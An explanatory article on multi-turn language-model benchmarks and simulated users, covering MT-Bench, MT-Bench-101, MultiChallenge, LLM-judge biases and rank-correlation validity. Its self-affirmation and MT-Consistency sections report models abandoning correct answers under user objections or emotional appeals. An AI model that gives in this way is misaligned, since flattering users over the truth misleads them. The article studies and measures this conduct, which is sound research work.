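# Multi-turn benchmarks for language models and the validity of simulated users

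## What multi-turn benchmarks are and what would make them valid

A multi-turn benchmark is a standard test of how a language model behaves over a conversation of several messages. Many older tests asked a model one question and scored its reply. In a multi-turn benchmark, the user's messages usually come from a script written beforehand or from a second language model that plays the user. Both are substitutes for people, so the meaning of the scores depends on how good the substitutes are.

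An invented example shows why it is worth testing a model over several turns. An online grocer's assistant can suggest recipes and fill a customer's basket. A customer writes that six friends are coming to dinner, one of whom has a peanut allergy, and asks for a menu. The assistant suggests grilled chicken with rice and, when the customer asks for the ingredients, puts the right ones in the basket. The customer then writes that the chicken sounds dull, asks for satay instead, and adds that the delivery slot closes in five minutes. The assistant swaps in a good satay recipe and adds a jar of peanut butter to the basket. Anyone who saw only the last message and reply would think the assistant had answered well, because the customer mentioned the allergy only in the first message.

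The assistant is the model under test, whose behavior the benchmark scores. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, so this conversation has three turns. The conversation history is everything earlier in the conversation that the assistant sees when it writes its next reply. The allergy was in the history, but the assistant failed to act on it. The customer's hurry is an example of pressure, which is anything a user does that makes good behavior harder, such as withholding facts, pushing back, losing patience or confiding distress.

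### Three ways to supply the user's side

With fixed questions, the benchmark's designers write all the user's messages in advance, and the model under test writes all the replies. Every model receives the same three messages from the customer, but the second and third follow that model's own replies. With a fixed history, the designers also write the assistant's earlier replies, and the benchmark tests only the next one. Every model then has the same chicken and the same basket to work with. The remaining design uses a simulated user, a language model instructed or trained to play the customer and respond to the model under test. Its brief might contain the allergy, the taste for satay and the deadline. The brief is the same for every model tested, but the wording and often the course of the conversation vary.

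Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, wrote the difference down as formulas for question-answering systems. In a simplified version, u is a user message, r a reply, and an asterisk marks whatever the authors wrote in advance:

- Fixed history: r₃ depends on u₁\*, r₁\*, u₂\*, r₂\*, u₃\*
- Fixed questions: r₃ depends on u₁\*, r₁, u₂\*, r₂, u₃\*
- Simulated user: r₃ depends on u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, u₃, and u₃ itself depends on u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂

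*Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), classes benchmarks with prewritten user messages as static evaluation, because the model's reply has no effect on what the user says next. This reasonable grouping includes two designs that differ in an important way. Some benchmarks fix only the user's questions, so a model's early mistakes stay in the history and can do damage later. Others also fix the earlier replies, which removes those mistakes. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of patients' follow-up questions to doctors, ran the same questions once with the model's own earlier replies and once with physicians' replies in their place, to find out whether models got worse because of their own errors or because later questions were harder.

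Fixed questions may not fit the model's earlier replies. Suppose the model under test answers the first message by suggesting a vegetable curry, or asks whether the guests eat meat. The third message will still complain that the chicken sounds dull, even though the model hasn't suggested chicken. The model has done nothing wrong, but its reply to that complaint can hardly be a fair test.

Li, Gao and colleagues measured how often prewritten questions stop working when a model's answers replace the recorded ones. They used QuAC, a collection of recorded conversations in which one person questions another about a text that only the second can see. They substituted the answers of the best of four models and read 100 of the resulting conversations. Of the prewritten questions, 23% no longer worked. In one conversation, the model had declined to name a band's first song, and the next question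 was "How did it fare?" The largest group of broken questions, 44%, contained a pronoun or phrase that no longer referred to anything. In 37% of that group, the model had given a different but correct answer to an open question, so a model can fail on the script without having made an error. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) describes the same problem in MT-Bench, an early two-turn benchmark, where some second messages refer to an example in the model's first reply.

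A fixed history cannot break in this way, because its authors wrote both sides to fit. However, the model has to continue a conversation it might never have had. If the benchmark also fixes the correct next reply, good alternatives count as errors. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, point out that in ReDial, a widely used set of recorded conversations about films, more than 80% of the cases list a single item as the right recommendation. A system that suggests another film the user would have enjoyed gets no credit.

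A simulated user can respond to the curry by saying it would prefer satay. But it also brings a second model's habits into the test. It may repeat the allergy when it asks for the satay, which a customer with five minutes left might well not do, and that would unintentionally make the test easier. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, relies on a simulated user, and *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that leaderboards built on τ-bench inherit whatever biases that user has. Some benchmarks are hybrids, such as *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction following in which a language model first plans all the user's messages and then rewrites each one to fit the assistant's actual replies.

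### Scoring the conversation

The most common scorer is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the tested model's replies and grades them or picks the better of two. A rubric gives the judge a list of specific questions, such as whether the final menu is free of peanuts and whether the assistant mentioned the allergy when the customer asked for satay. The rubric has to match what the benchmark scores. *ComplexIF* scores only the last reply and notes that a judge therefore cannot decide an item about turn 5 or the conversation as a whole.

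A task-state check uses a program instead of a judge to inspect what the model did, in this case by searching the basket for peanut products. The check takes few resources and leaves little room for argument, but it misses anything that doesn't affect the basket's contents. An assistant would pass if it wrongly told the customer that satay contains no peanuts, then failed to add peanut butter only because it was out of stock.

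### Construct and predictive validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or behavior it is said to measure. Suppose the grocer's test is said to measure memory for what users say. A model could remember the allergy and still fail because it does not know that satay sauce contains peanuts. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, recommend testing such side skills separately, which here would mean asking the model in a single message whether satay contains peanuts. The standard criteria for construct validity come from psychology, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces them to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity).

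Benchmark developers often haven't checked whether their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted modest evidence, such as the use of real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

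Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict a separately measured outcome, such as how many of the grocer's customers later complain. Bean and colleagues treat it as one kind of evidence for construct validity, but a test can have one without the other. If some models are better at everything, a test that fails to isolate memory may still predict complaints because it tracks general ability. In one case where prediction failed, Bernard and Balog compared the published scores of nine conversational recommender systems with real users' reported satisfaction and found a "striking disconnect".

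### Four claims that often pass for one

A paper that reports agreement between its automatic test and human beings may mean any of four things.

Validity may mean that the LLM judge agrees with people, giving the same conversation marks similar to a human reader's. Such agreement doesn't show whether a real customer would have had that conversation. Validity may also mean that the simulated user writes like people, with messages so similar in length, tone and sloppiness that a reader cannot tell them apart. It may mean that simulated users produce the same outcomes as people. For example, a shopping assistant would keep peanuts out of the basket about as often with simulated customers as with real ones. Or it may mean that the test ranks models as people would, so that the best assistant for real customers also comes first in simulation.

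In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) measured all of these separately, which is unusual. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine models. They checked candidate judges against the people's ratings and asked a judge to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. They also compared final results, such as whether a tutored student solved the problem, and measured the correlation between models' ratings in conversations with real users and in conversations with simulated users.

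The separation matters because success on one claim is poor evidence for another. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested simulated users of search engines in 48 runs. How well a simulator ranked search systems had almost no correlation (0.09) with how hard it was for a statistical classifier to tell its search sessions from real ones. On one set of 1,257 recorded sessions, the simulator that the classifier detected most easily produced the best ranking, with an agreement of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Some narrower measures of realism were more closely related to ranking quality, notably whether simulated users clicked as far down the results as real ones. These simulators produced clicks on artificially constructed rankings, so the numbers may not apply to conversation.

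In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated user that asked for a name, logo, description and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the two image files, while another supplied only text to paste into an image generator and left the workspace empty. The simulated user called both results "perfect". A real person might easily have typed either message, but such feedback doesn't distinguish finished work from unfinished work. The researchers then scored six simulators on how well they ranked nine agents, how closely their simulated users as a group behaved like real users, and how faithfully each simulated user kept to the goals and manner of the individual it represented. No simulator came first on all three. The reference ranking of the agents is also open to question, because the researchers derived it from real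 users' reactions as labeled by an LLM judge and assumed that the judge agreed with people.

### Rank correlation, and what it leaves out

Rank correlation expresses how far two measures put the same items in the same order. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (the reverse order). The usual version, Spearman's rho, takes the difference d between each item's two ranks and computes

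ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and no two items tie. Suppose five models have the following success rates, in percent, with real people and with two different simulated users:

| Model | People | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 69 |
| B | 62 | 84 | 56 |
| C | 55 | 79 | 61 |
| D | 48 | 71 | 47 |
| E | 40 | 66 | 41 |

Simulator X ranks the models in the same order as people do, so ρ is 1, but its scores are on average 23 points too high. Simulator Y swaps B and C, which puts each of them one rank out, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Its scores are off by only 3 points on average. X would be better for a company choosing between the five models, but it would badly mislead a company that will release any model with a success rate above 60%, because it gives model E a score of 66 when E fails most real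 customers.

High correlations are also easier to get by chance when a test compares only a few models. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 5 of those give a ρ of at least 0.9, so a test that ranked models at random would do that well about 4% of the time. The QuAC experiment compared only four systems. Li, Gao and colleagues ran the automatic tests and also had people talk to the systems, in 1,446 conversations. The fixed history swapped the bottom two systems relative to the human results, which gives a ρ of 0.8. The fixed questions reproduced the human order exactly, even with the broken questions included. But the top two systems differed by a tenth of a percentage point in the human results, and four systems are too few to show that one design is generally better.

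*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) illustrates the uncertainty with twelve search systems. It uses Kendall's tau, a related measure that equals the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. The simulated user reached 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.90. Readers of a benchmark often want to compare systems that are close in quality, and among the six closest, the figure was 0.33 on one year's data and 0.87 on the next year's.

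### Simulated users before large language models

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed simulated users in 1997 as a way to evaluate spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for booking flights. Researchers soon used them for training as well, because there were too few recorded calls for a system to learn from by trial and error. The 1997 model was a table that gave the probability of each possible caller action based only on the system's last action, such as asking for a destination. Because the model ignored everything earlier in the call, the simulated caller could give inconsistent answers. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a caller who is flying from New York and, when the system asks for a destination, answers New York. Later designs gave the caller a fixed goal to keep the answers consistent,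 though real callers often change their minds as they learn what is available.

Researchers at the time doubted that any of this was realistic. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005), in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained three simulators on recorded travel bookings and found that they could still distinguish simulated dialogues from real ones using simple statistics. The simulated dialogues had too few misunderstandings, and the two better simulators completed their bookings more often than real callers, perhaps because real callers lose patience and hang up. According to the 2006 survey, systems trained with such simulators learned to ask for both cities, the date, the time, the airline and the seat all at once, because the simulated caller always answered everything. A strategy could look excellent with the simulated user it was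 trained on and fail with a different one, and Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, observed that hardly anyone tested the strategies on people. The 2005 paper also warns about measuring realism by resemblance, since a simulator could get a perfect score for dialogue length by hanging up after the average number of turns. Zhou and colleagues found nearly the same problem in 2026. When they ended simulated sessions before the user had properly checked the work, the sessions came closer to real ones in length, and some of their scores for resemblance to real users went up.

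## Tests with scripted users: MT-Bench and MT-Bench-101

MT-Bench, one of the first multi-turn tests for chat assistants, consists of 80 pairs of questions that researchers wrote by hand in 2023, with no simulated user. A different team released MT-Bench-101 in 2024. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote its 1,388 conversations from beginning to end. In both tests, every model gets the same user messages. Leading models now score close to the maximum on both, so the published scores are mainly of historical interest, but later benchmarks adopted much of the tests' method.

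### MT-Bench: two questions written by hand

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues built MT-Bench because users strongly preferred chat assistants to the untuned models underneath them, but existing benchmarks, such as multiple-choice exams, could not be used to distinguish the two (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). MT-Bench has ten items in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each item consists of two fixed user questions.

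In one writing item, the user asks for an engaging blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The model receives the first request, its own post and the new instruction before writing its second reply. The second message makes sense after almost any post because it doesn't depend on the post's content, so it avoids the broken references that Li, Gao and colleagues found in QuAC. But someone planning to publish the post might respond to what the model wrote, by asking for a shorter version or objecting to the mention of a beach they never visited.

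A math item depends more on the first reply. The user gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then asks for an x such that f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, a correct first reply already contains the answer to the second question. If the model gets f(2) wrong, the wrong value stays in its history, and it must either notice the error or solve the equation from scratch.

In the usual version, GPT-4 reads the conversation, writes a short explanation and grades each reply from 1 to 10. It is told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. A model's score is the mean of its 160 grades. Suppose the rewrite of the Hawaii post gets a 3 because half its sentences start with the wrong letter. A 10 would have raised the model's overall score by 7/160, or about 0.04.

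In the other version, the judge compares two models' conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues found that the judge needs to see both conversations in full. When they put the two turns in separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes attributed one assistant's answer to the other. In one case, the user asked for a plan based on "your second example". One assistant correctly used its own second example, but GPT-4 marked it down because it checked the plan against the other assistant's second example.

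### What the expert votes validated

To check the judge, Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with people more than 80% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with each other. On the second turn, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 82%.

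These figures leave out ties, including every case in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 67% of the time. Random votes would agree 33% of the time. Without ties, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. GPT-4 was therefore least reliable when comparing similar models, and those comparisons matter most on a leaderboard.

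Two details of the method probably make GPT-4 look better as a judge. Zheng and colleagues themselves point out the first, with an example in which three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The second is that when someone disagreed with GPT-4, the voting page showed them GPT-4's reasoning and let them reconsider. People found the reasoning sensible in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers do not state whether the agreement figures use the original or revised votes.

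Even perfect agreement between the judge and the experts would validate only the judge, because the experts compared replies to fixed questions. Nobody asked them whether a person who had just received a blog post about Hawaii would want every sentence to start with A, or how often real conversations include such a request. Whether MT-Bench ranks models the same way as voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models on their own questions, is a separate matter.

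It is also unclear how much of the score reflects multi-turn ability. Zheng and colleagues trained several versions of a small model, Vicuna-7B, on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The version trained on whole conversations scored 6.00, and the version trained on only the first turn of each conversation scored 6.04. A third version, trained on 3,000 selected conversations, scored 5.95, although it was almost ten points behind the first on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The researchers' explanation is that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly. However, human voters favored Claude and GPT-3.5 more strongly on the second turn than on the first, so the second question seems to add some information.

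### Biases of the judge

Zheng and colleagues also measured three biases in the models they tried as judges:

| Judge | Same verdict when the answers swap places | Preferred a padded answer | Win rate for its own answers, relative to people's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% | 10% higher |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% | not higher |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% | 25% higher |

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing two answers of similar quality, and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. This was a hard test, because some of the pairs were nearly indistinguishable. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time.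 The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Grading one answer at a time avoids the problem, but they warn that such grades are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

To test for verbosity bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. The researchers consider the evidence on self-preference inconclusive, because the data were limited and they could not rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

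A wrong answer could also mislead the judge on a problem it could solve. One question asked for the total price of some books, which is $280. An assistant answered $295, and GPT-4 listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, added them up to $295 and declared the assistant right. When GPT-4 was asked the question separately, it answered $280. In 20 trials on math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. That fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution it had already produced independently.

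### MT-Bench-101: GPT-4 on both sides

*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines 13 tasks in three groups to identify which multi-turn abilities a model lacks, since a single average score cannot show this. Perceptivity is using context, such as remembering a detail, working out what "it" refers to or handling a change of topic. Adaptability includes rephrasing an earlier answer, reasoning with new conditions and responding to objections. Interactivity means asking for clarification and keeping a conversation going.

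GPT-4 wrote more than 1,000 dialogues for each task, following rules and handmade examples. Five annotators screened every dialogue, and the researchers kept only those that all five approved, roughly one in ten, which left 1,388 dialogues with 4,208 turns. The main criteria were that a dialogue should follow the rules for its task, add to the range of topics, differ from the others, and contain no factual errors, offensive content or questions about current events. Bai and colleagues had studied real conversations to draw up the tasks, but the listed criteria did not include whether a real user would write such messages, so the annotators' approval is little evidence that the dialogues are realistic.

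Bai and colleagues use each dialogue as a fixed history, which they call the "golden context." They test the model turn by turn, with GPT-4's earlier replies in place of its own. In six of the tasks, the model never answers the first message.

In MT-Bench-101, GPT-4 wrote the user's messages and the earlier replies, graded the results and came first, with 8.86 out of 10. As a check for favoritism, Qwen-72B-Chat also graded the top five models. It put them in the same order, but the gap between first and fifth place shrank from 1.48 points to 0.43. GPT-4 may also benefit from continuing conversations written in its own style, and changing the judge would not remove that advantage.

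### What a fixed history changes

In several tasks, models' grades rose as the conversation went on. Bai and colleagues call this improvement illusory, and one of their examples shows how it can arise. The user asks the assistant to turn instructions into polite requests, then supplies "Tell me the time" and later "Tell me your name". By the second instruction, the history already contains a finished rewrite, so the model only has to copy the pattern.

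They tested this explanation by running one model, ChatGLM3-6B, on two tasks with either GPT-4's replies or its own in the conversation history. One task supplied material piece by piece, as in the example, and the other required clarifying questions. The model's grades rose over the turns when the history contained GPT-4's replies, but gradually fell when it contained the model's own, because early mistakes carried over into later answers. The result is striking but narrow, because it comes from a single small model and two tasks with a repetitive pattern. Later experiments have varied the history with more models.

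Bai and colleagues kept the fixed history, partly because the conversations lost coherence when the model's own replies replaced it. A high score on MT-Bench-101 therefore means that a model can continue a conversation that has gone well so far, whereas people who use a weak model will often be in a conversation that has already gone badly.

### The lowest grade counts

MT-Bench-101 also has an unusual scoring rule that gives the whole dialogue the lowest grade of any turn. Suppose a judge gives the grocer's assistant 10 for its menu, 10 for filling the basket and 1 for adding peanut butter. The mean is 7, but the minimum is 1. A second assistant that suggests dull but safe meals and gets a 6 each time would score 6 by either method, so it would rank below the dangerous assistant by the mean but above it by the minimum.

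Bai and colleagues grade a dialogue by its lowest-scoring turn because, they argue, one bad reply can ruin a conversation whose parts depend on each other. They also meant this minimum rule to guard against the copying problem, since high grades on later turns cannot make up for a bad first one. To test the rule, they had five experts give an overall grade to each of 100 dialogues. GPT-4's grades agreed with the experts' 87% of the time under the minimum rule and 75% of the time with the mean, which is reasonable evidence that people judge whole conversations by their worst turn. Removing the detailed grading guidelines reduced agreement to 77%.

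The experts agreed with each other 80% of the time, so GPT-4 again seems to agree with people more often than people agree with each other. This advantage nearly disappears on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.672 among the experts and 0.676 when the researchers added GPT-4's grades.

The minimum rule makes tasks with longer dialogues look harder, even if no single turn is harder. If a model has a 10% chance of failing on any graded turn, independently of the others, it will fail at least once in 19% of dialogues with two graded turns and 34% of those with four. The choice of rule also has a large effect on scores. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) describes a software toolkit that reruns existing benchmarks under common settings. In its results for Multi-IF, a test of instruction following, Qwen3-Max scored 81.7% with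 means and 47.5% with minimums, and GLM-5 fell from 52.6% to 7.1%. The order of the models changed little. A reader therefore needs to know which rule was used to judge whether a score of 47.5% is good or bad.

### One objection, then the end

In two of the 13 tasks, the user objects to an answer. The answer is wrong in the 77 self-correction dialogues, where the model should fix it, and right in the 73 self-affirmation dialogues, where the model should stand by it. Each dialogue has two turns, and the judge grades only the reply to the objection.

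In one self-correction dialogue, the history contains the dangerous claim that diet and exercise alone are the best treatment for type 1 diabetes. When the user doubts it, one model replies only that it is 66% confident, and receives a score of 1. In a self-affirmation dialogue, the history correctly names Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open, but the user thinks it was Dominic Thiem. One model apologizes, tells the user they are right, and then names Djokovic again. It also receives a 1 because it contradicts itself.

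The two tasks are much more informative together. A model that gives in to every objection will do well at self-correction and badly at self-affirmation, and a stubborn one will do the reverse. In 2024, Llama2-7B-Chat scored 8.45 on self-correction and 4.97 on self-affirmation, which suggests that it mostly gave in. GPT-4 scored above 9 on both. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, there was a similar contrast in later results from FB-Bench, a Chinese benchmark, where leading models were about equally good at correcting mistakes but differed considerably in how well they held on to correct answers.

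However, GPT-4, not the model under test, wrote both the mistake about diabetes and the correct statement about the tennis. Self-correction therefore measures whether a model will fix an error attributed to it, which it might never have made itself. Self-affirmation partly measures knowledge, since a model that has not learned who won the tournament has little basis for repeating the correct answer when challenged.

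The pressure is also mild and brief. A real fan who remembers Thiem winning might insist, claim to have been at the match or get annoyed, but the scripted user objects once and the test ends. A model that would give in at the third objection gets the same grade as one that never would. MT-Consistency, another benchmark in the survey, challenges the model repeatedly and penalizes it more for changing its answer early. In its tests, emotional appeals and claims of expertise could sway even leading models. Its users are also scripted, but repeated challenges can at least show when a model gives in.

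### How the tests are used in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, MT-Bench separated models clearly. LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, Vicuna-13B 6.39, GPT-3.5 7.94 and GPT-4 8.99. GPT-4's score left only about one point of the scale for better models, and Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hy-MultiTurn* that leading models now score above 9. MT-Bench-101 also leaves little room to separate recent models. *UniDial-EvalKit* reports scores between 85% and 94% for nine of them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even under the minimum rule. The top four were within one point of each other, with overlapping 95% intervals. On Multi-IF, the same nine models ranged from 26% to 75%.

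Developers still run MT-Bench on smaller models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open Japanese models, reports English scores of 7.79 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 7.86 for the one with 32 billion, so the test hardly separates even these. The Japanese translation separated them somewhat better, at 7.54 and 7.82. These scores are comparable with GPT-3.5's 7.94 from 2023 only if the judge and its prompt were the same.

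Researchers also use MT-Bench to compare training methods, often with changes to the judging. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses its own judge prompt. *ShapLoRA* (2026) uses GPT-4 as an "unbiased reviewer" that reads two answers side by side and scores each out of 10. Zheng and colleagues had tried that format in 2023 and found that it made GPT-4's position bias worse, with consistent verdicts in 51.2% of cases instead of 65.0%.

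Other uses of MT-Bench have little to do with how well a model converses. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) uses the 80 MT-Bench prompts as one of six workloads for measuring how fast a model generates text. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), an audit of bias in LLM judges, reuses MT-Bench's single-answer grading and adds an instruction that an answer is poor if it ignores a constraint from the first turn. A documentation card for MT-Bench in *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists four reasons for caution: the judge's stylistic preferences, the restriction to English, the lack of any safety assessment, and a question set small enough for models to memorize.

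Newer benchmarks have mostly kept the LLM judge and made the conversations harder. *SEQUOR* (2026) follows MT-Bench in judging without reference answers but extends the conversations to 50 turns. Ye and colleagues wrote Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns, with dozens of irrelevant messages between an important detail and the request that depends on it. The best of the 22 model configurations they tested, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. MultiChallenge keeps the conversations short and instead uses ones that leading models had already failed.

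## MultiChallenge: conversations chosen because models failed them

In January 2025, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released MultiChallenge, a set of 273 conversations. By then, leading models had nearly perfect scores on MT-Bench. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (*MultiChallenge*, 2025) looked for conversations that these models would get wrong, and kept only those that at least three of six leading models failed. This selection made the test hard but also limits what its scores mean.

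Each conversation is a fixed history, so the benchmark scores only the last reply. The conversations have five turns on average and ten at most.

### Four kinds of failure

Instruction retention (69 conversations) tests whether a model keeps following an instruction from the first message. The user always says in that message that the instruction holds for the whole conversation, and never contradicts it later. In one example, a user organizing a children's film festival tells the assistant never to recommend films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. In the last message, the user asks for historical films that show diverse cultures, and the model must still apply the age limit.

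Inference memory (113 conversations) tests whether a model notices that a fact from earlier in the conversation matters to the final request. In one example, a user wants to take his girlfriend out for Italian food in Chicago and mentions that she has nut allergies. After choosing a restaurant, he asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home, and the model has to take the allergy into account. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues avoided final messages that ask for the fact directly, such as whether the girlfriend has an allergy.

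In reliable versioned editing (41 conversations), the user revises a document or plan several times and then returns to an earlier version. One user asks for "the plan we had before we adjusted the workshop's ending time". The model has to work out which version that was, reproduce it accurately and make the next change.

Self-coherence (50 conversations) tests whether a model contradicts what the assistant said earlier. In one conversation, the assistant explains how to set up an e-reader, and the step after connecting to Wi-Fi is to register the device. The user later says the e-reader is connected and asks the assistant to confirm that the only thing left is to choose a book. Most leading models agreed. The user's innocent mistake may be easier to let pass than the open objections in MT-Bench-101. As in MT-Bench-101, the earlier replies usually come from a different model than the one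 being tested, so the name "self-coherence" is slightly inaccurate.

### How a conversation got into the test

A planner model wrote an outline of the conversation from a topic, a description of a user and a definition of one of the four categories, including examples of failures. In one outline, a travel blogger is sad that a favorite restaurant in Marseille has closed, and asks for a reminder to write about it on the day of a planned visit. The blogger later changes the reminder without repeating the details, which tests whether the assistant remembers them.

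A second model played the user. Its prompt described it as a "vulnerability researcher" posing as an innocent user, and included instructions to hide what it was testing and leave out context the assistant could infer. For each conversation, the system picked the assistant, or responder, at random from six models: o1-preview, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B. After each reply, the planner checked for a failure and, if it found none, changed the outline to make the rest of the conversation harder. The system saved conversations in which the responder failed and discarded those that reached the turn limit without a failure.

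The prompts also prohibited the planner from manipulating the responder into a mistake and from counting a "99% correct" reply as a failure.

Human annotators then checked whether each conversation fitted its category and seemed natural, and how all six models answered the last message. They edited or discarded the conversations that fell short, and two further groups of reviewers checked the result. Producing a conversation from a generated draft took 74 minutes on average, compared with 154 minutes from scratch. Editing changed about a quarter of the generated text.

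MultiChallenge used a simulated user to write the test, but the test itself doesn't include one. The simulated user's job was to make models fail, which few real users try to do. The main evidence that the conversations are realistic is that trained reviewers found them natural. Reviewers can rule out absurd messages, but they can't tell how often people have conversations like these.

### One yes/no question per conversation

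Sirdeshmukh and colleagues first gave an LLM judge the whole conversation and the criteria for passing. Its verdicts matched those of human raters only about 37% of the time. The raters failed roughly 77% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them roughly 77% of the time. The LLM judge must have passed many bad replies, perhaps because it overlooked the same details as the models it was grading.

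Annotators solved this by writing a yes/no question for each conversation, which the judge could answer from the last reply alone. For the dessert recipes, the question is whether any of them contains nuts. The judge doesn't need the earlier mention of the girlfriend's allergy, because the annotator has already worked out that it matters. With these questions, GPT-4o agreed with the human raters about 94% of the time.

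But the questions are narrow. A model that forgot the allergy would pass if it happened to suggest a nut-free dessert such as panna cotta, and so would a model whose nut-free recipes were bad. The researchers also had to leave out conversations whose question was too difficult for the judge, which limits how hard the test can be.

The 94% came from replies by the original six models, and the judge may have been less reliable on others. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported that GPT-4o, as the judge, "frequently mis-scores" replies. OpenAI published a second set of scores judged by o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, and all eight models scored higher. GPT-4.1 rose from 38.3% to 46.2% and GPT-4o from 27.8% to 39.9%, so the gap between them shrank from 10.5 points to 6.3. GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model, rose from 15.0% to 31.1%.

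### What selection by failure does to the scores

Suppose two assistants each fail 5% of ordinary conversations, but their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only conversations that the first assistant failed, the first will score 0% and the second about 95%. The difference comes entirely from the choice of conversations.

MultiChallenge has a milder version of this problem, because its conversations were not selected using a single model. But the selection rule still capped the six models' average score at 50%, however capable they were, because at most three of them could pass any given conversation. The actual average was about 23%. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues emphasize that every leading model scored below 50%, which is much less surprising given the rule.

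MultiChallenge acknowledges that its benchmark is "inevitably biased against" the six models used to select its conversations. It argues that the bias cannot be overwhelming, since every open model tested later still scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. But its other results suggest that the bias is substantial. Llama-3.2-3B scored 16.9%, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than a hundred times larger, scored 16.5%, and GPT-4o scored 12.9%. On versioned editing, the small Llama passed 15 of the 41 conversations and the large one passed 4. This is probably because the large model's failures helped determine which conversations went into the test and the small model's did not, rather than because the small model is better at editing.

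Experiments on older tests showed the same pattern. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) covered four tests of language understanding and 18 models. The researchers used one model at a time to filter out the items that were easy for it, then scored all the models on what was left. Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for all the models. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the models' ranking depended on which one did the filtering, and models built on the same base as the filter did especially badly.

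Phang and colleagues also found that filtering left a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed. This makes sense because a model can "fail" an item when the item itself is unclear. MultiChallenge may also have included such items. Scale AI later revised the conversation or grading question for 54 items, a fifth of the total, largely to remove ambiguity.

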